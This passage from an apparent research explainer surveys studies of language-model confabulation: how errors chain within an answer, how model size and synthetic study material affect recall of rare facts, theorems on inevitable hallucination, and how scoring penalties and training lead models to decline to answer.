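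Odds, the ratio of unsupported to supported claims, don't have this ceiling. In Chakrabarti's fit to the 401 prompts, the odds rise over the course of an answer by a factor of about 1.5 for the smallest model, 2.7 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 3.1 for the largest. Larger models deteriorate more on this measure too, but most of the difference is among the very small ones.

Chakrabarti then looked at consecutive claims. The relative risk is the probability that a claim is unsupported when the previous claim was unsupported, divided by that probability when the previous claim was supported. Some subjects are harder than others, so the comparison includes only answers that contain both supported and unsupported claims. It covers four Qwen3 models, none larger than 8 billion parameters.

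| Qwen3 model (parameters) | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Unsupported after a supported claim | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 80% | 74% | 1.08 |
| 1.7 billion | 68% | 48% | 1.40 |
| 4 billion | 60% | 39% | 1.54 |
| 8 billion | 50% | 29% | 1.71 |

As the models grow, errors become less common both after a supported claim and after a mistake. The relative risk rises because errors after a supported claim fall faster. A reader can therefore infer more about the next sentence from a larger model's mistake than from a smaller model's.

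The pattern alone doesn't prove that one error causes the next, since the obscure parts of a life story may be close together. Chakrabarti therefore intervened while the models were writing. Where a model disagreed strongly with a larger one from the same family, the intervention made the words with the most unusual disagreement less likely while keeping the average disagreement the same. Unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74%. This supports a causal link, but the intervention relies on information from a larger model, which a chatbot writing alone wouldn't have.

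Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, took 111 wrong answers to questions about obscure facts and replaced the first false statement in each with the correct one. When the models continued from there, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. Replacing the first false statement with a different false one reduced later errors about as much. What a model has already written clearly affects what it writes next, but the improvement in these answers didn't depend on the replacement being true.

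The later errors in a chain may also be harder for software to detect. One common method, semantic entropy, samples a model's answer several times and measures how much the meanings differ, on the theory that a guess will vary. In Chakrabarti's data, this signal was 28% to 34% weaker for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a run, and these later claims were nearly four times as numerous. Once a model has written a false statement, its repeated attempts at the next sentence tend to agree. This is better evidence than the degradation figures that errors move to less visible places, though these models also had no more than 8 billion parameters.

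The study is a single-author preprint, and its largest model is small by 2026 standards. All the models ran with reasoning off. The study is a reason to check the end of a long answer as carefully as the beginning, but it doesn't show that larger models confabulate more.

Chakrabarti calls the result a case of inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse on a task. The best-known factual example is TruthfulQA, a test that Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans built around popular misconceptions. Larger models scored lower on it because they imitated people's mistakes. This is nearly the opposite of why models get birthdays wrong, since popular myths are common in the training text. TruthfulQA predates ChatGPT, so it is now mainly of historical interest, but it showed early on that a larger model can improve on one kind of falsehood and get worse on another.

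### Missing knowledge or faulty reasoning?

The studies disagree about where the remaining errors come from. Sadi and colleagues asked the models for each missing fact on its own, with no earlier mistake to influence the answer, and the models got only 2 of the 111 right. The models lacked these facts rather than failing to use them. Chakrabarti attributes a growing share of the error to how a model selects one wording among several, which more knowledge wouldn't fix.

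In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), physicians annotated models' answers about case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The models had to put the events of a case in order, interpret laboratory results and suggest diagnoses. The physicians traced 64% to 72% of the remaining hallucinations to faulty reasoning and most of the rest to missing knowledge.

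The choice of tasks explains much of this contrast. The medical models were given the case report, so they seldom needed to recall an obscure fact, and mistakes about order are more likely in a task about the order of events. Sadi and colleagues asked for obscure facts and gave the models nothing to read. Kim and colleagues also count any misleading medical content as a hallucination, including reasoning errors that a stricter definition of confabulation would exclude. Neither result shows what share of errors in everyday use comes from each cause.

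The cause of an error affects how hard it is to find. Someone can catch a wrong date or drug name by looking it up, but has to reread the patient's record to catch a symptom in the wrong place in the history. If models gain knowledge faster than they improve at this kind of reasoning, a growing share of their mistakes will need the slower check. The physicians' figures are consistent with that, but they don't cover the same tasks over several generations of models, so they can't show a trend.

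The trend in Queen and Zou's results suggests that reasoning errors can fade as well. Five of the nine findings about reasoning that they re-tested no longer hold. Their examples, such as counting letters and doing arithmetic in other bases, have answers that a program can verify, so they may be a poor guide to clinical judgement. Weaknesses in judging have been slower to fade. Three of their ten findings about models as judges, reviewers and raters have persisted or strengthened, including models' tendency to favour their own output. This tendency matters wherever developers rely on one model to catch another's false claims, though it isn't itself confabulation.

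## Can larger models learn the rare facts?

Larger models learn more rare facts, and the best now answer many questions of a kind that no model could answer in 2022. Studies from that year concluded that making models bigger was not a realistic way to fix this. Later work suggests that models struggle with rare facts mainly because those facts are repeated too little in training, and that the largest models often store a fact but fail to produce it when asked.

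### Early reasons for pessimism

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how accuracy depends on the number of training documents about a fact. For a question about where Dante was born, for example, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The method is rough. They read one matching document for each of 300 questions, and a third contained enough information to answer the question, while another 27% had something relevant.

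BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when its training text contained about 10 relevant documents, and over 55% when it contained 10,000. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of relevant documents, so each further gain of the same size took several times as many documents as the one before.

Two checks suggest that questions about rare facts are not simply harder. People given the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. It changed little on the rest, because the first model had seldom answered those correctly.

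For questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. If that trend continued, a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy, about six million times as many as BLOOM has. The paper's introduction gives a figure of a quadrillion (10¹⁵), which is still thousands of times BLOOM's size. Collecting more web text was also unlikely to help much, because datasets that different teams had assembled contained much the same facts at similar frequencies.

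Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) were more pessimistic about size in *When Not to Trust Language Models*. They built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions drawn from the public fact database Wikidata, and used monthly Wikipedia page views to estimate how much the web discusses each subject. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 15%, one with 20 billion scored 16%, and GPT-3, the largest they tested, scored 19%. Nearly all the improvement from size was on questions about popular subjects. Even the low scores probably include some correct guesses, because a model can often infer someone's country from their name.

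Current models score far higher on comparable questions. Calderon and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on facts from Wikipedia pages. Their figures imply that it got about 60% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages right when it answered directly, and about 79% when it could reason first. Their standard was also stricter than PopQA's, because they counted a fact only if the model could answer four differently framed questions about it.

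### Slow progress, then fast

For years, AI researcher Bojie Li has asked new models about the USTC Hackergame, an annual computer security contest run by a Chinese university's Linux user group. In May 2024, GPT-4o recognized the contest but invented the names of its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones. Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) turned this habit into a test of 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. The questions cover facts that a model can't work out from other facts, such as the year a museum opened, or a computer scientist's field and one example of their work.

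Across 93 models with public weights, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters, factual accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. Among 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models gained only 0.13 points a month over older ones of the same size, too small a gain to distinguish from zero. On reasoning tests, by contrast, small new models match much larger ones from a few years earlier.

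The 16-point figure partly reflects how Li built the test. Li assigned each question to a tier based on which of six reference models, ordered by size, could answer it, and weighted all tiers equally. The reference models alone would therefore produce a slope of about 17 points, whatever facts the test contained. The lack of improvement over time is more informative because it suggests that better training methods have done little to improve this kind of knowledge, at least in open models.

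Within a single tier, Li describes accuracy as an S-shaped function of the number of parameters, *N*:

Accuracy = *L* / (1 + exp(−*k*(log *N* − *m*))).

Here *L* is the highest accuracy that models can reach on the tier, *k* is how steeply the curve climbs, and *m* is its midpoint. Making a model somewhat larger improves its accuracy a lot near the midpoint but hardly at all far below it. If the same holds for the obscure questions in PopQA, the models of 2022 were on the flat lower part of the curve, and extending their trend would greatly overestimate the model size needed.

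Results on Li's sixth tier fit this account. Accuracy among the open models rose by only 8 points per tenfold increase in size, but GPT-5.5, whose size OpenAI has not published, scored 67%. This comparison overstates the closed models' advantage, because the tier contains only questions that Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter open model, got wrong and Gemini 3.1 Pro got right. On the seventh tier, which Gemini 3.1 Pro also failed, the best models score 22% to 28%, partly through lucky guesses. So the best models still miss rare facts, but the facts they miss are now much more obscure.

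### Is there enough room?

A model has a finite number of parameters, so it can store only a limited amount of information. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated the limit by training small models on biographies of invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birth date, a university and an employer, chosen at random so that the models could learn them only by memorising. The six attributes contain 47.6 bits of information per person, or about 8 bits each, which is enough to pick one of 256 equally likely options.

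Models exposed to each fact 1,000 times in training stored about 2 bits per parameter, while models exposed to each fact 100 times stored about 1. Any statement of the fact counts as an exposure, so 1,000 different sentences giving the same birthday count as 1,000 exposures.

These figures allow a rough estimate for a model with a trillion parameters. Suppose that a fact takes 10 bits, slightly more than in the biographies, and that stating it once takes 10 tokens. Suppose also that the model trains on 30 trillion tokens, all of them spent on stating facts. Then:

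- Facts that fit = parameters × bits per parameter / bits per fact.
- Facts that the text can cover = training tokens / (exposures × tokens per statement).

| | 1,000 exposures per fact | 100 exposures per fact |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per parameter | 2 | 1 |
| Facts that fit | 200 billion | 100 billion |
| Facts that the text can cover | 3 billion | 30 billion |

In both cases, the model has room for more facts than the text contains. Real training text covers far fewer facts because it constantly repeats the famous ones. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a single pass through a large web crawl might state the capital of the United States a million times. Many rare facts appear only once or twice, and a theoretical lower bound on errors also starts from this observation.

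The estimate has a wide margin of error. The models in the experiments had at most half a billion parameters, and real models also need parameters for grammar and reasoning. If only a tenth of the trillion parameters were free for facts, the model would have room for 10 billion facts, fewer than the 30 billion it could learn at 100 exposures each. Space would then be the tighter limit, though not at 1,000 exposures. Li also cites a much more pessimistic estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising Wikidata alone would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data.

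Models need more exposures to learn a fact when their training data also contains irrelevant text. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, the models stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge at 100 exposures as they did without the junk. At 1,000 exposures, the loss shrank to a factor of 1.3, so the models had enough capacity but needed more repetition to use it. Adding a special token to the start of each useful passage, much like a trusted site's name at the top of its pages, reduced the twentyfold loss to twofold.

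### Repeating rare facts on purpose

If repetition is the main limit, developers can write more text about rare facts, or have a model write it. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) asked a model to propose ways to study a given document, such as putting its events on a timeline, linking them to related facts or quizzing itself. The model then carried out each suggestion, and the results became its new training text.

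They tested the method on 3,449 SimpleQA questions whose answers are in Wikipedia, using Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters.

| Extra training on the relevant Wikipedia pages | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| The pages themselves, repeated | 16% |
| Paraphrases | 26% |
| Generated questions and answers | 48% |
| Active Reading | 66% |

The last score equals the original model's score when it was given the relevant pages. Repeating identical text helped much less than rewriting it in varied ways. Earlier experiments with invented biographies help explain this. Models trained on a single version of each biography could recite it but could hardly answer questions about it.

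This first test used only pages that answered a question, about 0.1% of Wikipedia. The score fell substantially when Lin and colleagues added more pages. They fixed most of the problem by making larger adjustments to the weights at each step and mixing in more ordinary text, then applied the method to all six million articles. The table compares the resulting model, WikiExpert, with others on SimpleQA, which tests obscure facts, and TriviaQA, which tests better-known ones.

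| Model | Parameters | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 7.3% | 64.3% |
| WikiExpert | 8 billion | 23.5% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | 17.1% | 82.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 24.9% | 82.9% |

WikiExpert beat a model fifty times its size on obscure facts but was well behind it on common ones. This undermines the extrapolation to 10¹⁸ parameters, which depends on facts that are rare on the web staying rare in training. Li may have found so little progress at a fixed size because the developers of general-purpose models have not rewritten rare material on this scale. Size still helps when the method is the same. On the smaller set of pages, a 70-billion-parameter model that generated its own study material reached 77%.

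WikiExpert's study material was a trillion tokens long, roughly 170 times the length of English Wikipedia, and training went through it four times. Rewriting all 30 trillion tokens of the imagined training run as thoroughly would produce about 5 quadrillion tokens. Developers would have to choose which rare facts were worth the effort, and the others would remain rare in the training data.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is a basic limit, because a model must memorise arbitrary facts one by one, so the number of training examples has to grow at least in proportion to the number of facts. Active Reading is consistent with that argument, since it works by generating the examples. In practice, then, how many rare facts a model learns depends on how much developers will spend on generating them.

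Partial learning can also produce more convincing mistakes. When asked who won the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, one intermediate model named Geoffrey Hinton, who won it in another year. The model had learned enough from the page to name a real winner, and a reader who vaguely associated Hinton with the award might not check the answer.

### Stored but hard to recall

WikiExpert still missed more than three quarters of the SimpleQA questions. At 2 bits per parameter, it could hold 16 billion bits, more than Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain. Some answers may not be in Wikipedia, and the model may store less than 2 bits per parameter in practice. It may also have stored facts that it could not produce when asked.

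Calderon and colleagues designed a way to separate these possibilities. They chose 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the article's text up to the point where the fact appears. They counted the fact as stored if the model could complete the sentence or answer a question placed there. They then asked about the fact without the article, in two wordings and in both directions, such as where a band first played and which band first played there. They counted the fact as known only if the model answered each of the four questions correctly more than half the time.

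GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall 26% to 34% when answering directly. They failed most often on rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it directly recalled 85% of the popular ones but only 63% of the rare ones.

Missing knowledge is a bigger problem for small models. Calderon and colleagues found that the smallest version of Google's Gemma 3 they tested, with 1 billion parameters, had failed to store 85% of the facts, while the 27-billion-parameter version had failed to store 23%. As that share fell, the share of facts that were stored but inaccessible grew, reaching as much as 40%. Model size may explain why this result differs from that of Sadi and colleagues, whose models had mostly not stored the facts they failed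 to recall. In another test, Sadi and colleagues found that two 2.8-billion-parameter models, trained on the same text but with different architectures, each answered only 3 of 200 SimpleQA questions.

The 95% to 98% figure may be somewhat too high. About 100 words of context from an article narrow down the possible answers, so a strong model might infer a fact it had never stored, although Calderon and colleagues tried to select facts that the context did not give away. Wikipedia also covers relatively prominent subjects, whereas many of the obscure researchers in Li's test have only 10 to 50 citations. We have no reason to expect models to have stored nearly everything about people like them.

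A model can recognise some facts that it cannot recall. GPT-5 recalled 83% of its stored facts when the question followed the order of the original text, and 74% when the question reversed it. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models tested. A model might therefore reject some of its own wrong answers if it considered the right one alongside them.

### What reasoning recovers

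Models that reason before answering recall more. In the tests by Calderon and colleagues, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly, compared with 5% to 20% of those it had not stored. It helped more with rare facts, raising Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts by 20 points when they were rare and 11 points when they were popular.

Recalling a date involves no steps to work through, so it isn't obvious why reasoning should help. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two reasons. One is the extra computation. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think", repeated to the same length, its accuracy on SimpleQA Verified was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. The benefit increased until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens, then declined.

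The other reason is that recalling related facts helps the model recall the answer. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the same model with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning. However, they measured how often at least one of many attempts was right, and someone who asks only once usually gains less.

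A model can also confabulate the reminders. Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, with web search, to check every fact in the reasoning. They found that attempts containing a false fact were substantially more likely to end in a wrong answer. Choosing attempts whose stated facts were all correct improved accuracy. An overseer could use the same signal, although checking every step takes much more work than checking one answer.

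Reasoning does not help models recall the rarest facts. Li compared 30 pairs of models with and without reasoning and found an average gain of 2.3 points, ranging from a loss of 11 to a gain of 17. The benefit was greatest for moderately obscure facts and disappeared in the hardest tier. Some models also decline more questions when they reason, and the test counts a refusal as a miss, so the average understates how much reasoning helps recall.

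Further training may improve recall without a larger model. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that four reasoning models did not reason as well as they could when answering trivia questions. An explicit instruction to think step by step, which such models don't need for mathematics or programming, helped. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, also improved recall. This training requires questions with known answers, so it is easiest to provide for facts that people can already check.

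### Facts that nobody wrote down

All these methods need a source that contains the fact. A museum's opening year may appear in only one local history, but a developer who has the book can train a model on it, and a reader who has it can check the answer. No text records what two people agreed in a meeting without minutes, or why a customer who spoke to no one walked out of a shop. Developers can't train a model on these answers and readers can't look them up, so a larger model can only estimate them or decline to answer.

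Private records fall between the two. A hospital's notes or a company's accounts may be missing from every training set. The doctor or accountant who has them can quickly spot a false statement about them, but an outsider may have no way to check it. A model of any size needs search or an update to learn about events after its training ended.

Judgements about causes, such as why a campaign failed, are harder still, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Training on thousands of similar cases could make a model's explanations more plausible and perhaps more often right, but it would not supply the missing evidence.

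As models learn more rare facts, they therefore mainly stop making errors that someone with the right source could have caught. Models can't learn facts that were never recorded, and overseers have no source for checking answers about them. Errors about such facts are likely to make up a growing share of the remaining errors unless models learn to decline these questions.

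## Must some confabulation remain, or can models decline to answer?

A model that declines every question it can't answer need not confabulate. Researchers have proved that a model trained only to imitate text must make up some rare facts, and that every model fails on some input. Neither result gives an error rate for a chatbot that can say it doesn't know. In practice, models that decline usually withhold some correct answers too, and developers can most easily teach models to decline on questions that have an answer key.

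### Facts that appear only once

Developers first pretrain a chatbot to predict text, which produces a base model, and then post-train it to follow instructions and answer questions. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved that base models must get some arbitrary facts wrong. No rule can predict these facts, such as who ate a tuna sandwich at which café last Tuesday. A phone keyboard is right to suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but a model that writes whole sentences about such facts from scratch will usually write false ones.

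How often a base model errs depends on how many facts the training text mentions only once. Suppose the text contains 1,000 statements about people's lunches, and 200 of them describe a lunch that appears nowhere else. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses this 20% share to estimate the chance that the next statement would describe a lunch the text hasn't mentioned yet. A base model that matches the statistics of the text must therefore give about 20% of its probability to lunches that aren't in the text. It has no way to distinguish the ones that happened, and far more of them are false than true, so about 20% of the lunches it describes will be false.

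In the simplest version of the theorem,

Hallucination rate ≥ *M* − miscalibration − 300 × *F* / *H* − 7 / √*n*.

Here *n* is the number of training documents, *M* is the share of those documents whose fact appears exactly once, *F* is the number of true facts of this kind and *H* is the number of plausible false ones. Miscalibration measures how far the model departs from the statistics of the text. The bound holds with at least 99% probability over the choice of training documents. The last two terms are tiny when *n* and *H* are large.

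The model can memorise facts that appear only once in its training text, so it doesn't have to get them wrong. The share of facts that appear only once is a proxy for those the text missed altogether. More text may not help, because in many kinds of data this share stays roughly constant as the collection grows.

The proof assumes that the training text has no errors, each document contains at most one fact, the model writes without a prompt, and unseen statements are on average equally likely to be true. It also needs an assumption about how evenly probability is spread over the unseen facts. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without this last assumption, the error term grows with the amount of training text until the bound guarantees nothing.

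Kalai and Vempala also identified errors that their theorem does not make unavoidable. They saw no statistical reason for models to invent references, because published papers appear repeatedly in reference lists, CVs and indexes. They held the same view of errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, and in summaries, which a checker can compare with the source. Invented citations have since become rare in the best models, which is consistent with their analysis.

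### Writing true statements and recognising them

Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to questions and to models that can say "I don't know". They start by observing that a model that writes true statements can also be used to recognise them, because it must give them more probability than false ones. So if true statements about some kind of fact are hard to recognise, they must also be hard to write.

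To make this precise, they imagine a test in which half the items are genuine responses from the training distribution and half are errors chosen at random. The model accepts an item as valid if it gives that response a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible wrong responses. They then prove that

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |*V*| / |*E*| − δ.

- err is the probability that the model produces an error when it writes.
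- err_iiv is the share of test items that the model misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "Is-It-Valid").
- |*V*| is the number of valid responses to a question. If this number or |*E*| varies between questions, the formula uses the largest |*V*| and the smallest |*E*|.
- δ is a gap in probability. It compares how much the model and the training distribution each give, in total, to the responses that the model accepts.

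Suppose a base model is asked for people's birthdays. It has learned the birthdays for 80% of the questions, and the other 20% are about people who don't appear in its training text. Birthday questions in that text are always followed by a date. Each question has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". For an unfamiliar person, the model spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates.

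1. For familiar people, the model accepts the right date and rejects the wrong ones, so it makes no mistakes on the test.
2. For unfamiliar people, every date has a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects them all, including the right one. Right dates for unfamiliar people make up half of 20% of the test, so err_iiv is 10%.
3. The model and the training text both give 80% of their probability to the accepted responses, so δ is zero.
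4. The bound is 2 × 10% − 2/364, or about 19.5%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365 of 20%, or about 19.9%.

If the model instead says "I don't know" about every unfamiliar person, it makes no errors when it writes, though it still misclassifies 10% of the test items. All its probability now goes to responses it accepts, but those responses make up only 80% of the training text, which never includes "I don't know." That makes δ 20%, and the bound falls below zero.

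The word "calibrated" can mislead here, because δ measures how far a model departs from its training text, not how well its confidence matches its accuracy. A model that declines questions departs from text that always answers them. It is still perfectly calibrated in the usual sense, since it is sure of the dates it gives and always right. Pretraining keeps δ small because a model that gave the accepted responses too much or too little probability could predict the text better by correcting the imbalance. Post-training is not constrained to keep δ small.

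For arbitrary facts, the inequality leads back to facts seen once. The singleton rate, sr, is the share of the *N* training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2 / |*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*) / √*N* − δ.

If the singleton rate for birthdays is 20% and δ is zero, the bound is about 18.9% for a billion training examples and 7.7% for a million. For 10,000 examples, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative.

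The same inequality also covers errors that a better model would avoid. Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, chose each word from the previous two alone. Such a model has to finish "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" in the same way, so it gets at least half of these completions wrong. Any modern model uses the pronoun to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". Arbitrary facts, however, contain no pattern for a better model to find. The theory therefore predicts that they will cause a growing share of errors as models improve, unless models decline those questions. Many of these errors, such as wrong birthdays, are easy to check.

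### An input on which every model fails

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, reached a broader conclusion. They treat a model as a program that turns one string of text into another, and the truth as a function *f* that gives the only correct output for each input. Any mismatch counts as hallucination. Their proof uses a diagonal argument, the method by which Georg Cantor showed that some infinite sets are larger than others:

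1. List all the models of some kind, such as all those that run in a reasonable time, at every stage of their training: *h*₀, *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on.
2. List all possible inputs: *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on.
3. Define the truth so that *f*(*s*₀) differs from what *h*₀ outputs for *s*₀, *f*(*s*₁) differs from what *h*₁ outputs for *s*₁, and so on down the list.
4. Every model on the list is now wrong about at least one input.

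A small change makes each model fail on infinitely many inputs. If *f*(*s*ᵢ) differs from the outputs of every model up to *h*ᵢ, then *h*₅, for example, is wrong about *s*₅ and every input after it.

The proof defines the truth as whatever contradicts the models, so nothing about birthdays or drug doses follows from it. It is more informative about long computations. For example, the number of strings of *n* letters from a two-letter alphabet doubles with each extra letter, so a model whose running time grows more slowly than that can't list them all once *n* is large enough. Xu and colleagues add that their theorem does not apply to a model that gets outside help, such as from a database.

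Declining to answer only partly avoids this argument's conclusion. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, although their formal definition would count "I don't know" as a mismatch with the correct answer. But if a model answers any question outside its training data, that answer would be wrong under some possible version of the truth.

A model can fail on infinitely many questions and still rarely make an error. Suppose that half of all questions asked are *s*₀, a quarter are *s*₁, an eighth are *s*₂ and so on. A model that is wrong about *s*₂₀ and everything after it then errs about once in a million questions. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) proved in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that enough good training data can bring the probability of an error as close to zero as one likes, even if the model still fails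 on infinitely many inputs. But this could take far more data than anyone has, since a model has to learn arbitrary facts one at a time.

Mohsin and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion from the diagonal argument and related theorems: that failures "scale with capability". The diagonal argument doesn't support this, because it applies to weak and strong models alike and so can't show whether errors become more or less common as models improve. They also prove that every model fails on infinitely many questions about whether a given computer program will ever stop. But that proof allows only yes or no as answers, and a model that could say "I don't know" could avoid answering wrongly.

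None of these theorems gives an error rate for a deployed chatbot. The diagonal argument contains no probabilities. Using the statistical bounds would require the singleton rate for each kind of fact, and even then they would describe a base model answering questions in the proportions found in its training text. Users ask a different mix of questions, and post-training and search both change the answers.

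### Why tests reward guessing

A system that never confabulates is easy to build. Kalai and colleagues describe one that uses a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It would be of little use, but it shows that errors are not inevitable. They argue that useful models keep guessing because of how developers score them.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten widely used benchmarks. Nine mark each response right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, grades on a scale, but "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains a fabrication. Under right-or-wrong marking, a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while declining earns nothing. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its doubts. Search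 doesn't remove this incentive, because when it finds nothing, guessing still scores higher on average than declining.

Their remedy is to tell the model how confident it should be before it answers. If the threshold is *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *t* / (1 − *t*) points. A guess that has a probability *p* of being right is then worth, on average,

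*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*),

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*.

| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Value of a 60%-confident guess | Value of an 80%-confident guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (errors are free) | 0 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

A model with 60% confidence in an answer should give it when the confidence threshold is 0.5 and decline when the threshold is 0.75. The paper lists the penalty for an error at 0.75 as 2 points, but its formula gives 3. The net score on AA-Omniscience deducts one point for each error, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5.

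Kalai and colleagues want question instructions to state the confidence threshold, including in established tests such as the programming benchmark SWE-bench. If the penalty for wrong answers is unstated, developers have to choose one level of caution for every use. If the threshold is stated, the same model can guess freely in a pub quiz and decline to give a drug dose when it is unsure. Testers can also vary the threshold and check whether the model's behaviour changes as it should. Instead of declining, a model can sometimes give a less precise answer, since "sometime in autumn" may be right when "30 September" would be a guess.

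### What declining costs

Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, and the results show how much abstention can matter. The last two rows can be calculated from the others.

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Score if errors are free | 22 | 24 |
| Score if an error costs 1 point | −4 | −51 |

The newer model gave about a third as many wrong answers, and its accuracy was only two percentage points lower, yet a leaderboard that counted only right answers would rank it below the older model. It could still have been more cautious, because only 46% of its answers were right. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, it would have scored higher by declining every question. The two models differ in more than their willingness to decline, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training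 a model to do so.

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, tested that training on two small models, using reinforcement learning on four-option questions from medical entrance exams. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 1, and "I don't know" earned an amount *r* that they varied. Answering with confidence *p* earns 2*p* − 1 points on average, so answering scores better than "I don't know" only when *p* exceeds (1 + *r*) / 2. The second column of the table gives this threshold.

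| Reward for "I don't know" | Confidence needed | Granite, 2 billion parameters: right / wrong / declined | Qwen, 4 billion parameters: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

The thresholds explain much of this. At the lowest reward, a random guess among four options meets the threshold, and neither model declined anything. Before training, Granite got 47% of the questions right. If it can't tell which ones those are, its best policy at a threshold of 65% is to decline everything, which it did. Qwen was better at choosing which questions to answer. At the highest reward, it got 82% of the questions it attempted right, compared with 67.5% when it had to answer everything.

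As Qwen became more cautious, however, it also gave fewer right answers. When it could decline but had no extra training, it got 65% right and 27% wrong. Training at the highest reward lowered both figures by 17 percentage points. If a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right answer adds, the score does not improve. If a wrong answer subtracts three times as much, the score rises from about −16 to 17. The test had only around 100 questions, so small differences mean little.

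Teaching the model to decline open-ended mathematics problems was harder. Granite almost never said "I don't know" on its own, so reinforcement learning had almost no such answers to reward, and the model still declined no problems after training. Jha and colleagues therefore first trained it on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After further reinforcement learning, the model declined 39% of the problems. Wrong answers fell from 54% to 26%, and correct answers fell from 46% to 35%.

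Asking a model to abstain can also work. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, told GPT-4o to decline when the evidence was insufficient. On 50 test items, its hallucinations fell from 30% to none, but it also declined one of the ten questions it could have answered. An automatic filter that blocked inconsistent or unsupported answers allowed all ten answers, but when two sources disagreed, the filter usually failed to stop the model from confidently repeating one of them.

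### Inside the decision to answer

Nguyen and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers or declines. Before the model wrote anything, they compared its score for the most likely first word of an answer with its score for the most likely first word of an admission of ignorance. In 97.6% of cases, the difference correctly predicted whether the model answered or declined.

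They then attached an adjustable gate to each component of the model and trained the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, first while pushing all of them open and then while pushing all of them shut. They call the components whose gates resisted the pressure the commit-abstain circuit, which typically contains about 5% of a model's components. Those that promote answering tend to act in earlier layers, while the push towards declining comes mostly in the last fifth of the model, often too late and too weakly to reverse the decision.

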